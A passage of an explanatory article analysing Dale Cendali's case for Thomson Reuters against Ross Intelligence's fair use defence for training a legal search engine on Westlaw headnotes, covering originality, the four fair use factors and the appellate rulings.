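# Dale Cendali's case against fair use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

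## The dispute, the copied material and the course of the case

Dale Cendali, a copyright litigator and partner at the US law firm Kirkland & Ellis, represented the publisher Thomson Reuters in its lawsuit against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that used material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to train a rival search engine. She argued that copyright protects headnotes, the short statements of law that Westlaw's editors write about judges' opinions, and that Ross's copying was not fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. She signed the written argument on appeal, *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025), with her colleagues Joshua Simmons and Miranda Means, and argued the appeal in court in June 2026. The three lawyers accepted that training AI on copyrighted works may sometimes be fair use, but denied that it can be when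 the copier is building a commercial substitute for the original.

Cendali's client, Thomson Reuters, won on 29 September 2026, when the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected Ross's fair use defence. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) described the ruling as the first of its kind from a US appeals court. Many other judges have similar questions before them, and Ritti and Whitford's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (2026) put the number of copyright cases against AI developers at more than 100. Most of the public argument in those cases is about generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or music, which Ross's product did not do.

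### Headnotes and the people who write them

Nobody in the United States can own a judicial opinion, so anyone may copy or sell one. West Publishing, now part of Thomson Reuters, was among the private companies that printed court decisions when few official reports existed. Its successor, Westlaw, offers the opinions online and adds its own material, including headnotes. Each headnote states one point of law from an opinion, appears above the opinion, and links to the passage it draws on. Westlaw's editors also file each headnote under the Key Number System, a classification of legal topics, so that a lawyer can find headnotes on forgery, for example, from many cases.

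The editors are lawyers who follow detailed guidelines, which Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves described in the Third Circuit's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). A headnote should be clear and concise, stay within 800 characters where possible, and include only the facts essential to the legal point. It may state a rule in the abstract or give the rule's result on the facts of the case, but it leaves out the court's reasoning. Editors generally follow the court's own language, because accuracy matters most. They must also give each headnote enough context to make sense to a reader who does not have the opinion.

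Those last two instructions are in tension, and each side relied on one of them. Ross's lawyers cited the instruction to follow the court's language and concluded that a headnote does little more than repeat the judge's words. Means and colleagues emphasized what the editors must decide for themselves: which points of law deserve a headnote, how many to write, how to word them, which passage to link to each and which Key Numbers to assign. Their main evidence was two sworn declarations by Laurie Oliver, who manages the editing of US cases at Thomson Reuters.

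Thomson Reuters registered its copyright in Westlaw, including the headnotes, the Key Number System and the synopses at the top of opinions. It expressly claimed no copyright in the opinions.

### How Ross made its training data

Ross began with three computer science students at the University of Toronto who entered a competition built around IBM's Watson computer. They wanted lawyers to be able to search by asking questions in ordinary language instead of combining keywords with operators such as AND and OR. The company they founded had roughly ten million judicial opinions to search, but it lacked a way for a program to identify which passage answered a given question.

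To train its machine-learning program, Ross needed many examples of legal questions matched to passages that answered them well or badly. It asked Thomson Reuters for a Westlaw subscription. Thomson Reuters refused, and Cendali's side later cited the refusal as evidence of Ross's bad faith. Ross then hired LegalEase Solutions, an outsourcing firm that was already a Westlaw customer. LegalEase and its subcontractor, Morae Global, wrote about 25,000 question-and-answer memos, which the parties call the Bulk Memos.

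According to the contractors' working guides, parts of which Means and colleagues reproduced, a contractor opened a topic in the Key Number System, went through its Key Numbers and listed the headnotes under each. Each distinct headnote was meant to produce one memo, so the guide's example topic, forgery, with 293 headnotes, would produce 293 memos. The contractors also used a bot to collect material from Westlaw in bulk.

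The next step in the guide was to turn a headnote's statement into a question. The guide's example comes from a case about a replica of a sixteenth-century Spanish galleon, which its creators had built from a used school bus. After the replica was destroyed, they sued under Nevada law, and the jury found for the defendant on that claim. One Westlaw headnote to the opinion, on damages, describes these events in some detail. Another, under the heading of abandoned and lost property, doesn't mention the ship: "Under Nevada law, abandonment of property may be inferred from acts done." The guide's model question used the same twelve words in a new order: "May abandonment of property under Nevada Law be inferred from acts done." A contractor who followed the example did not need to read the opinion to write the question, because a Westlaw editor had already identified the point of law and separated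 it from the facts of the case.

The contractors then had to supply the answers. Each memo set out four to six passages from judicial opinions, and each passage carried one of four grades:

- great, if it responded completely to the question;
- good, if it mostly did;
- topical, if it did so only in part;
- irrelevant, if it did not respond at all.

Every memo needed at least one passage of each grade, so that the program would be trained on poor answers as well as strong ones. Montgomery-Reeves noted that the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. In the Nevada example, that would be the part of the galleon opinion from which the editor had drawn the rule about abandonment. The memos thus used both the editors' wording of the headnotes and their matching of headnotes to passages.

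Ross converted the memos into a machine-readable format and trained its program on them. The program identified patterns in how the questions related to the graded passages and applied those patterns to new questions. A lawyer who typed in a question got back passages quoted from existing opinions. The search engine wrote no text of its own, and its users never saw the copied headnotes, as Ross's lawyer on appeal, Mark Davies of White & Case, told the judges.

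By the time the case reached the Third Circuit, Ross still disputed that the copying was illegal, but it no longer contested that the contractors had copied Westlaw headnotes or that it was responsible for what they did.

### Originality and fair use in outline

To win a copyright case, an owner must show that it holds a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work without permission. In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that originality requires only that the author create the work independently and with a minimal degree of creativity. An author who reports facts or law can meet that test through the choice and wording of the material, but gains no rights over the facts or the law.

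Fair use comes in only after that. It is a defence, which means that it excuses copying that would otherwise infringe, and the party that did the copying has to make it out. Section 107 of the US Copyright Act directs judges to weigh four factors:

- Factor one is the purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the use was commercial and whether it was transformative, that is, whether it had a further purpose or a different character from the original's.
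- Factor two is the nature of the copyrighted work. Highly creative works get stronger protection than factual ones.
- Factor three is the amount taken, in quantity and in importance.
- Factor four is the effect of the use on the market for the original, or on its value. It takes in markets that the owner might reasonably enter as well as those where it already sells.

The statute sets no formula for combining the four factors, so a party can lose on two of them and still win on fair use. This mattered in this case because the trial judge found that two factors favored each side.

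### From the complaint to the Supreme Court

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in the federal district court in Delaware in May 2020. It alleged copyright infringement and tortious interference with contract, which means inducing someone to break an agreement with another party. Ross closed its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, but Cendali's side disputed that explanation. The case continued after the platform closed.

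Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge sitting temporarily as a trial judge, heard the case. In December 2022 Thomson Reuters asked him for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that is available when no material fact is genuinely in dispute. Ross also sought summary judgment on fair use. On 25 September 2023 Bibas largely denied both sides' requests. He found that copying had taken place and rejected several of Ross's lesser defences, but he left the originality of the headnotes and the question of fair use for a jury.

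The case did not reach a jury. As the trial date approached, Bibas reviewed the evidence again, told the parties that he was inclined to rule for Thomson Reuters on infringement after all, and let them file new motions. Ross later described this as an abrupt change of mind, and Means and colleagues replied that Ross itself had proposed the second round on fair use. At the hearing that followed in 2024, Simmons addressed how close the headnotes were to the opinions. Cendali focused on Ross's aim of taking business from Westlaw, according to Crowell & Moring's *Flattened fair use factors fall flat with US judge*.

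On 11 February 2025 Bibas reversed himself, writing that "Wisdom does not always find me" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Amici Back AI Company's Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment*, 2025). He held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use of them was not fair. He found that factors one and four favored Thomson Reuters and outweighed factors two and three, which favored Ross. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* described the ruling as the first time any US court had reached a conclusion on fair use and AI training data.

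A decision of this kind normally can't be appealed until the trial ends. On 4 April 2025, however, Bibas paused the trial and certified two questions for interlocutory appeal, which a higher court hears while the case is still running. The questions were whether the headnotes and the Key Number System are original as a matter of law, and whether Ross's use of the headnotes was fair. He said he remained confident in his ruling. The Third Circuit agreed to take the questions.

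Ross's first question on appeal was whether "a short quote or paraphrase" of a judge's holding can be copyrighted at all, according to the list of filings kept by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. In their summary, Thomson Reuters' lawyers described a company that copied a competitor's original editorial content to build its own commercial product. Ten outside briefs supported Ross, including some from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, library associations and technology trade groups. Twelve supported Thomson Reuters, whose backers included Disney and other film studios, the record industry, book publishers and Relx, the owner of Westlaw's main rival, Lexis.

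Cendali and Davies argued the appeal on 11 June 2026 before Montgomery-Reeves and Judges L. Felipe Restrepo and Emil Bove. Ritti and Whitford reported that Restrepo, sounding incredulous, asked Davies whether Ross could win with only two of the four factors, the second and third, on its side. Davies answered that fair use was a multi-factor test. On 29 September the panel affirmed Bibas's order, holding that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair. The court kept its reasons sealed for a short time, so the public at first knew only the result.

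Ross had until 3 November to seek a rehearing, under an extension that Thomson Reuters did not oppose, according to PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026). Ross then asked all the active judges of the Third Circuit to take up the case. Its lawyers complained that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court refused on 2 December 2026, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026), published on the technology news site Paktechstan. The article also reports that Ross's lawyer Yaira Dubin, of the firm Gibson Dunn, confirmed that the company will petition the Supreme Court. The justices accept only a small fraction of such petitions.

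Even a refusal there would not end the lawsuit, because Bibas granted only partial summary judgment. A trial is still due in Delaware on the rest of the Westlaw material, Ross's liability for its contractors' copying, and the claim of interference with contract.

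## Are Westlaw's headnotes original, and how much did Ross take?

Ross's most direct way to win was to show that the headnotes were not original. Means and colleagues responded by citing Supreme Court precedent, then evidence of the choices Westlaw's editors make.

### Who wrote the headnote

The precedents begin with two Supreme Court cases from 1888. In *Banks v. Manchester*, judges on Ohio's highest court had written both the opinions and the headnotes. The Court held that nobody could own either, because what judges write in their official role belongs to the public. In *Callaghan v. Myers*, a reporter of Illinois decisions had written the headnotes himself, and the Court upheld the copyright in them. The outcomes depended on who wrote the headnotes, not on how closely the wording followed the opinions.

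The Court discussed both cases again in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020). Georgia claimed copyright in the annotations to its official code and lost 5–4, because the majority treated the state's legislature as the annotations' author. The Court contrasted this with *Callaghan*. Means and colleagues quoted its reference to "the reporter's copyright interest in several explanatory materials", including headnotes. They told the Third Circuit that this settled the matter and that Ross had ignored such statements in its opening brief.

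These cases establish that a private editor can own the copyright in a headnote, which defeats any rule that headnotes as a class belong to the public. They don't establish that every headnote is original, and *Callaghan* is a century older than the modern test. That test comes from *Feist*, in which a publisher copied listings from a rural telephone company's white pages. The Court held that the company's effort in collecting the names and numbers did not entitle it to copyright, because copyright requires creativity and the company had shown none in listing its subscribers alphabetically. Cendali's side therefore had to prove that the editors make creative choices, not just that they work hard.

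### Comparing a headnote with its source

Means and colleagues pointed to the editors' decisions about selection, wording and links, and also to the variety of the results. They argued that different West editors write different headnotes, as do the editors at Lexis. If an opinion determined its own headnotes, competing editors would write the same text.

Bibas looked at the texts themselves. At the 2024 hearing Simmons agreed to provide a side-by-side comparison of headnotes and opinions, and said that the judge "can easily decide that for himself", as *Flattened fair use factors fall flat with US judge at hearing* reported. Ross's trial lawyer, Warrington Parker, promised a comparison too. Bibas's 2025 opinion for the District of Delaware contains one, and the example happens to be a headnote on *Feist*:

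| Supreme Court's opinion | Westlaw headnote | Memo question |
|---|---|---|
| "Original, as the term is used in copyright" | "Originality, for copyright purposes" | "Does originality for copyright purposes" |
| "means only that the work was independently created by the author" | "means that the work was independently created" | "mean that the work was independently created" |
| "(as opposed to copied from other works)" | omitted | omitted |
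| "and that it possesses at least some minimal degree of creativity" | "and has some minimal degree of creativity" | "and has some minimal degree of creativity" |

The headnote has 18 words, 14 of which appear in the opinion's 37-word sentence. The editor cut the explanation in brackets, replaced a clause about usage with "for copyright purposes" and simplified the verb at the end. The memo question repeats all these changes. This is strong evidence of copying from Westlaw, because a contractor working from the opinion would be unlikely to make the same edits. The edits are much weaker evidence of creativity, since the editor sensibly shortened a sentence and reasonable people could disagree about whether that takes a creative spark.

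### Why the ruling covers 2,243 headnotes

Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes whose text closely resembled the corresponding memo questions but differed significantly from the opinions, as Montgomery-Reeves recounted. Bibas started with those and compared each headnote with its question and opinion. He concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 headnotes, and he left the remaining 587 out of his ruling.

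Keeping to these headnotes helped Thomson Reuters seek summary judgment, because Ross could hardly dispute its own expert's findings and little remained for a jury to decide. It also excluded Thomson Reuters's weakest headnotes, those that reproduce an opinion word for word. A memo question that matches a verbatim headnote also matches the opinion, so the wording can't show which one the contractor copied. *Banks* also weighs against a publisher's claim to own a judge's exact sentence.

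Means and colleagues therefore accused Ross of attacking a ruling that Bibas had not made. They wrote that Ross wanted a rule that headnotes can never be copyrighted and described them as mere quotations, although Bibas had expressly declined to grant summary judgment on headnotes that copied opinions verbatim.

But Bibas's reasoning went further than his ruling. He compared a judicial opinion to a block of marble, which nobody can copyright, and the editor to a sculptor who decides what to cut away. On that view, even a word-for-word extract is original because the editor chose it from the opinion.

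### Ross's case against originality

Ross disputed that step. Its lawyers argued in their opening brief that isolating a sentence from an opinion does not make it copyrightable, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). The objection has some force against paraphrases too. Westlaw tells its editors to follow the court's language, and an editor who rewords a rule of law freely is likely to misstate it, so a good headnote contains less of the editor's own expression than a poor one.

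The Third Circuit's earlier decision in *Southco v. Kanebridge* (2004) supports this argument. The court denied copyright in a hardware maker's part numbers because the maker's numbering system dictated every digit. If house rules and the conventions of legal publishing likewise fix the content of a headnote, headnotes should not be copyrightable either. Means and colleagues denied that convention dictates the headnotes, and Lexis's headnotes support them because they differ from Westlaw's, whereas Southco's system allowed only one number for each part.

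The *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025), filed in support of Ross, argued that an individual headnote is not a copyrightable work at all. *Feist* protects the way a compiler selects and arranges material, but that protection does not extend to the individual items. When an editor decides to write ten headnotes for a case, or files one of them under abandoned property, the creativity lies in the collection and does not obviously make any single sentence original. Means and colleagues replied that Ross had ignored selection and arrangement. Bibas's marble comparison offers a way to find originality in a single headnote, by treating it as a selection from the opinion.

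Ross also relied on merger. Copyright covers the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. When people can express an idea in only a few ways, judges refuse to protect any of them, because owning the words would amount to owning the idea. Ross argued that a point of law is such an idea. Bibas briefly rejected the defence because "there are many ways to express points of law from judicial opinions". Means and colleagues cited Third Circuit precedent, including *Educational Testing Services v. Katzman* (1986). Anyone may test grammar or algebra, but the court in that case protected questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, because an examiner can test the same skills with other questions.

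How many ways there are to express an idea depends on how one describes it. A rival editor could restate the *Feist* headnote by writing that a work is original if its author made it independently and with a little creativity. That conveys the general rule and borrows few of the Court's words. But a lawyer may need to know that the standard is "some minimal degree of creativity", because later judges will apply those words. An editor who has to state the rule in its binding terms has few options, all of which resemble the Court's sentence. Bibas's short answer does not address this problem.

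### The exchange over the Seymour headnote

The judges showed little sympathy for Ross on originality at oral argument. According to the Third Circuit's *Transcript from the audio recording of the oral argument* (2026), Montgomery-Reeves told Davies that the bar for originality "doesn't seem very high." She said she had looked at many of the headnotes and that some changed the opinion's language significantly, yet Ross's position was that none was original enough. Davies called the differences trivial and said that what judges write belongs to the public. Montgomery-Reeves asked, "How are they taking the opinion away from the public?" Davies agreed that Ross could have written its questions from the same opinion.

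He preferred to talk about one of the ten headnotes to *Seymour*, a five-page opinion. Ross's reply brief had set the headnote beside the opinion in a table to show how little the editor had changed. Bove drew the opposite conclusion from the table. He pointed out that Ross had needed two sets of ellipses to line up the texts because the editor had taken three sentences from a paragraph, removed the citations and condensed the rest. He called the result a copy but still found in it "judgments made about what to call out".

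Davies conceded that there "may be discretion" but denied that it was creative, since the editors aimed to track the opinion. He also objected that *Seymour* was the other side's best example. Bove accepted that nobody saw "some remarkable level of creativity" in the headnotes, but *Feist* does not require that much, so his remark did not weaken Thomson Reuters's argument for originality.

### The appellate ruling on originality and merger

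In upholding the copyright, Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the undisputed evidence showed "a creative spark". According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the ruling, the court found that spark in the editors' decisions about which points of law mattered and how to state them. The court expressly left open whether a verbatim headnote would qualify as original, because none of the 2,243 was verbatim. No appellate court has therefore endorsed Bibas's view that even an exact extract is original, and Ross's question about "a short quote" of a holding remains unanswered.

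The panel also did not decide whether the Key Number System is original. Ross never challenged its originality in its briefs, so the court treated the issue as forfeited.

The ruling also left Ross without its merger defence. Dave Hansen of the Authors Alliance, a US non-profit that promotes wide access to authors' work, objected strongly in the group's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), hoping that only three judges would end up getting the doctrine "spectacularly wrong". Merger is most persuasive for headnotes like the one on *Feist*, which restate a single sentence that already serves as a legal test. It is far less persuasive where an editor has condensed a long paragraph, since another editor could have condensed it differently. Ross weakened its case by insisting that all 2,243 headnotes were unprotected, because the judges could reject that position without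 sorting the close cases from the easy ones.

### Factor two: how creative are the headnotes?

A work can be original enough for copyright but only slightly creative, and the second fair use factor takes that into account. Bibas found that this factor favored Ross because a headnote requires editorial judgment but less creativity than a novel or a work of art. Bove's remark about the headnotes' modest creativity supports that finding.

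Means and colleagues argued that Westlaw's content reflects "a significant investment in the creativity of its attorney-editors". They cited *Wall Data v. Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department* (2006), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated the years and millions of dollars spent on a software product as weighing against fair use. The argument is in tension with *Feist*, under which investment can't create a copyright. Judges can perhaps still consider investment when they weigh fair use, but the cost of a work is a poor guide to how creative it is.

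Ross wanted factor two to count for more than Bibas had allowed, and so did its supporters in the *Innovators* brief. Davies told the panel that headnotes were not poetry, and noted that the Supreme Court had begun with factor two in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a case about software code. His preferred authority was *ASTM v. UpCodes*, which the Third Circuit had decided two months earlier. In that case, a company had published technical standards that the law incorporated. The trial judge found that the standards were primarily factual and that copying them in full was reasonable, and the Third Circuit affirmed, according to Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*. The analogy to headnotes is weak. People need the text of an incorporated standard to know what the law requires of them, but no law incorporates a Westlaw headnote, and anyone can find the law behind it in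 the opinion.

The panel found that factor two still favored Ross, but only slightly. As Brinsa reports, the judges reasoned that the headnotes were largely factual and that Thomson Reuters had already published them.

### Factor three: how much did Ross take?

Davies told the judges that Ross had copied 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That would be 22,400 headnotes, about ten times the 2,243 in Bibas's ruling, which are 0.008% of the total. Davies's figure is closer to the size of the whole training set, since the contractors wrote about 25,000 memos and their guide called for one memo per headnote. His percentage therefore overstated the copying at issue in the appeal, if anything.

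Means and colleagues argued that Ross's taking was substantial even if the percentage was small. They wrote that Ross had copied thousands of entire headnotes, and that the editorial content was "the heart of Westlaw", without which researchers "would just have the haystack". The idea that a short extract can be the heart of a work comes from *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). The magazine *The Nation* had printed about 300 words from former President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir, including parts of his account of pardoning Richard Nixon. The Supreme Court rejected the magazine's fair use defense, even though the words were a tiny fraction of the book.

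The comparison only partly works. *The Nation* picked out the passages that readers most wanted, while Ross's contractors went through legal topics and took the headnotes they found there. Westlaw's editorial content as a whole may well be its heart, but Ross took only a small part of that content. Davies argued that after training on that part, the program could answer any sort of legal question because it had learned how legal language works. He offered this as proof of innovation, but it also suggests that a small number of headnotes was quite valuable to Ross.

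The percentage has a weakness too, because it depends on what counts as the work. Davies measured the copying against all 28 million headnotes. But earlier in the argument, while discussing market harm, he had said, "The copyrighted work here is the headnote". If each headnote is a work, Ross copied thousands of whole works.

Bibas had given factor three to Ross for another reason. He relied on *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the *Google Books* case, in which Google scanned millions of complete books to make them searchable but showed users only snippets. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, focused on how much text Google made available to the public as a possible substitute, rather than on how much it copied along the way. Ross's users saw no headnotes, so Bibas found for Ross on this factor. Cendali's side contested this use of the case. *Google Books* does not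 excuse all copying that the public can't see. The Second Circuit also asked whether Google needed complete scans and found that it did, because a search of incomplete books would miss results.

Ross had no such need, and that decided the issue on appeal. Brinsa reports that the Third Circuit held that Ross had taken more than necessary, because the opinions were freely available and Ross had no transformative purpose. The court added that each headnote is a complete work. Davies had little room to argue necessity because he had already agreed that Ross could have written its questions from the opinions.

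The result on factor three depends heavily on how the court views Ross's purpose. If the judges had accepted training as a transformative use, they would have had to ask how many headnotes such training reasonably requires, and 0.08% might have looked modest. Instead, the appeal judges found one factor slightly in Ross's favor, while Bibas had found two.

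## Was Ross's purpose different from Westlaw's?

On factor one, Cendali argued that Ross copied Westlaw's headnotes to build a commercial product that did the same job as Westlaw. Ross replied that it had used them for a new purpose, to teach a computer program how lawyers' questions relate to judges' language. Both accounts are true but incomplete, and the judges had to decide whether to assess Ross's purpose by the training or by the product it meant to sell.

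### The test from Warhol

Cendali relied mainly on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Warhol had made a series of portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. When Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one for a magazine cover and paid Goldsmith nothing. The foundation argued that the portrait was transformative because it gave the photograph a new meaning. The Supreme Court held that a new meaning was not enough and compared the uses instead. Goldsmith also licensed her photographs of Prince to magazines, so the two pictures served substantially the same purpose. If a commercial use has the same purpose as the original, or a highly similar one, factor one will probably weigh against fair use unless the copier has some other justification.

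Ross could not dispute that its use was commercial, because it had agreed in a joint statement of facts that its platform was for profit and competed with Westlaw. Its lawyers argued instead that Bibas had "erroneously zeroed in" on commerce, which they said matters less when the copied work is functional. Means and colleagues answered that this confuses factor one with factor two. Ross had some support from *Google v. Oracle*, where the Supreme Court observed that many ordinary fair uses are commercial. But the Court discounted Google's commercial motive largely because it found the use transformative, so Ross still had to show a different purpose.

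Means and colleagues called the two purposes identical and supported this by describing what a user does. A lawyer can type a question into Westlaw in ordinary language and get back a headnote linked to the passage that answers it. Ross's search engine took the same question and returned passages that answered it. Bibas had taken much the same view in 2025, writing that Ross was using the headnotes "as AI data to create a legal research tool to compete with Westlaw", in a passage that Jenner & Block quoted.

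Ross objected that this reasoning left no room for innovation, because "virtually any unauthorized use of the headnotes" would result in a legal research platform. Means and colleagues called the argument "incomprehensible", since anyone can build such a platform without copying Westlaw. The objection deserves a better answer, because if a court describes a headnote's purpose as broadly as helping people with the law, nearly everything a lawyer might do with one shares that purpose.

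A commercial company can still have a different purpose. Ross cited *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), in which a federal appeals court allowed the company behind the plagiarism detector Turnitin to store students' essays. Turnitin used the essays to detect plagiarism, which is not why students wrote them. Ross also compared itself to Google in the *Google Books* case. Means and colleagues replied that Google's search gave people information about the books and directed them to the originals, whereas Ross's engine didn't let users search Westlaw or direct them to it. In both *iParadigms* and *Google Books*, the new service did something the copied works did not, but Ross's service helped lawyers find law, which is also the purpose of headnotes.

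### Training or finished product?

Ross could best argue that its purpose was different by pointing to the training. ChatGPT Is Eating the World records that Ross's second question on appeal was about its "internal use" of the headnotes in memos for a search engine "that produced only non-infringing outputs". Editors write headnotes for lawyers to read, but Ross used them to train a neural network and showed none to its customers.

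In its opening brief, Ross called its use of the headnotes "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). Law360 reported that the brief also pointed to the small share of headnotes Ross had used as a sign that it wanted them for training. This makes some sense, because a company that wanted the headnotes for their content would have needed far more of them. Davies told the judges that the network had "learned the semantic relationships in the legal context". Davies also distinguished *Warhol*, because the magazine in that case printed a picture that reproduced the photograph, while Ross's results contained only quotations from judges.

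According to the Third Circuit's transcript, Bove asked Davies several times how Ross's engine differed from "what happens when I log into Westlaw in the morning". Davies said that factor one concerned the use of the copyrighted work, and that Ross's product worked very differently on the inside. After Bove complained of "a lot of dancing", Davies conceded that for a user who wants to find a case, "at some level, they're the same", but he denied that this made the use unfair. He said Ross's engine differed in that users could ask questions in natural language and it could not invent cases, because it returned only quotations. When Restrepo asked how the technology was transformative from the user's perspective, Davies returned to the training, in which Ross had taught its model "how to think like a lawyer".

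The concession was damaging, but Cendali also had to address the training. Bove described the case in two ways. In the version he guessed she would like, the headnotes were a cheat sheet to opinions that everybody could read, and Ross took a shortcut. In the other, Ross used the headnotes to train a technology materially different from Westlaw's. Bove asked what the record contained about the nature of that training. Cendali replied that training was "just a means to an end", and that the ends were "dueling legal research platforms".

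*Warhol* does not settle which of them was right. The foundation's copy was also the thing it licensed, so the Court did not need to separate the purpose of copying from the purpose of the product. Ross's copies, however, were not the product it sold. The Court did insist on examining the specific use that the owner complains of, which helps Davies, because Thomson Reuters was complaining about the copying of headnotes into memos. But nobody trains a search engine for its own sake. If a company could always name training as its purpose, almost any copying done to train a machine would count as transformative, even copying meant to replace the original.

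Cendali's second answer did not depend on the means-and-end argument. She said Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI search tools on its headnotes, starting four years before Ross existed. Montgomery-Reeves named one such tool, WestSearch Plus, in her opinion. That would make the purposes similar even if the judges looked only at training. Davies disputed the comparison, saying that the evidence pointed to a 2011 algorithm, that Westlaw used headnotes only to reach other headnotes, and that Ross's deep neural network was a different kind of technology. When Bove pressed Cendali for a comparison, she did not go into the engineering. She cited her side's brief and returned to what users received, "lists of cases and quotes". That left Davies's technical distinction largely unanswered, although a new search method does not by itself give the search a new purpose.

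### Did Ross need to copy?

Ross also had precedents for intermediate copying, meaning copying done while building a product whose output does not contain the copied material. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a game company copied the code of Sega's games and translated it into a form programmers could read, to learn how games communicated with Sega's Genesis console. It then wrote its own games to run on the console. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), a software company copied the PlayStation's built-in program while developing software that let people play PlayStation games on a computer. The Ninth Circuit found fair use in both cases.

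These cases help Ross more than Cendali's side allowed. Connectix's software competed with Sony's console, so direct competition did not rule out fair use. In *Sega*, the court separated Accolade's direct purpose in copying the code, which was to study how the console worked, from its ultimate purpose of selling games. Davies wanted a very similar distinction between training and product. In 2023 Bibas himself had thought the cases might protect Ross if its program had only studied patterns of language in the headnotes.

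By 2025 he no longer thought so, for two reasons. The earlier cases concerned computer code, and in them the copying depended "in part on the need to copy to reach the underlying ideas", as Sookman (2025) quotes him. People cannot read console code in the form it comes in, so the companies had to copy it to find out which parts were unprotected. Headnotes are in English, and Ross already had the opinions, so it did not need to copy the headnotes to reach the ideas in them.

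Means and colleagues built on the second reason. They pointed out that *Sega* and *Sony* do not bind the Third Circuit, and they quoted *Sega* for the rule that copyright law covers intermediate copies too. That quotation proves little, because the Ninth Circuit went on to hold that the copies in *Sega* were fair. Their stronger argument was that the Ninth Circuit had allowed such copying only if disassembling the code was the only way to reach its ideas and functions, and the copier had a legitimate reason to seek them, such as compatibility. Ross did not need its product to work with Westlaw, and its own expert admitted that Ross could have developed the platform independently. Cendali told the judges that Ross "didn't need to copy us" because it could have analyzed the cases and written its own question-and-answer pairs.

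Ross answered that the law does not require copying to be strictly necessary, and *Google v. Oracle* supports this. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming platform for its Android phones. Programmers used these lines as labels to call up ready-made functions. Google could have invented new labels, but programmers would have had to learn them. The Supreme Court found the copying fair because it let programmers use skills they already had on a new kind of device. Means and colleagues described that copying as necessary for compatibility, which makes the need sound stricter than it was. In *Warhol*, too, the Court wrote only of copying that is "reasonably necessary" for a new purpose.

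But the looser standard still requires a reason for copying the particular work. Google copied Java's labels because programmers already knew them, and no substitute could have given it that advantage. Ross needed legal questions matched with good and bad answers, and lawyers could have written those from the opinions it had, so using the headnotes saved labor. Means and colleagues noted that in *Sega* there was no evidence that Accolade had been trying to avoid doing its own work.

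### The argument about bad faith

Cendali's side also asked the court to weigh Ross's conduct against fair use, beginning with its use of LegalEase to get Westlaw material after it was refused a subscription. Means and colleagues added that Ross had tried to enter Westlaw under false identities. They quoted *Harper & Row*, where the Supreme Court said that fair use presupposes good faith. Their closest precedent was *Los Angeles News Service v. KCAL-TV* (1997), in which a television station was refused a license to some footage and got a copy from someone else. The Ninth Circuit treated this as bad faith.

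Bove noticed that Ross had not fully answered the charge in its reply brief, and he asked about Ross's communications with the law firm Dentons, which seemed to concern an earlier attempt to get the material. Davies said Ross had paid for its database and memos and had pirated nothing. He cited *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), in which a rap group had asked for permission to parody the song "Oh, Pretty Woman" and been turned down. The Supreme Court held that the refusal did not count against the group, since asking may simply be a way to avoid a lawsuit.

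Bove asked whether such cases made bad faith irrelevant or whether it had merely failed to outweigh the other considerations. Davies said that the Supreme Court had "strongly" suggested in *Google v. Oracle* that bad faith does not matter, but he acknowledged that the Court had not needed to decide the question. The refusal alone is therefore weak evidence for Thomson Reuters. The alleged false identities are more serious, since *Campbell* does not excuse deception, but they are at least as directly relevant to the separate claim of interference with contract. Davies wanted to leave them to that part of the litigation.

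### Setting generative AI apart

Cendali's side did not ask for a rule against training AI on copyrighted works. Means and colleagues wrote, "There may be factual circumstances where such copying is a fair use." They told the court that this was "not a generative AI case" and that generative AI allows for "wholly new works". This narrow argument made the appeal easier to win, because the judges could rule for Thomson Reuters without deciding anything about chatbots. It also let Cendali use a decision that at first looks bad for copyright owners.

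In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), authors sued the AI company Anthropic for training its Claude models on their books. Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, found the training transformative. He compared the models to a reader who learns from books to write something different. Ross relied on this reasoning, and Davies told the panel that other trial judges had called AI training spectacularly transformative. But Alsup had distinguished Ross's case and agreed with Bibas about it. He wrote that Ross had trained "a competing AI tool for finding court opinions" with material from a system for finding court opinions.

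Cendali quoted the passage at length, and it was probably her best answer on AI precedent. Alsup didn't need to decide whether Bibas was right, so his agreement isn't binding. But his reasoning in both situations rested on what the trained system was for, which fits her view that training takes its purpose from the product. Oddly, because his distinction favors new expression, it can be harder on Ross's engine, which returned only judges' words that nobody owns, than on a generative model, whose text may compete with the books it learned from.

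### Innovation, access to justice and national security

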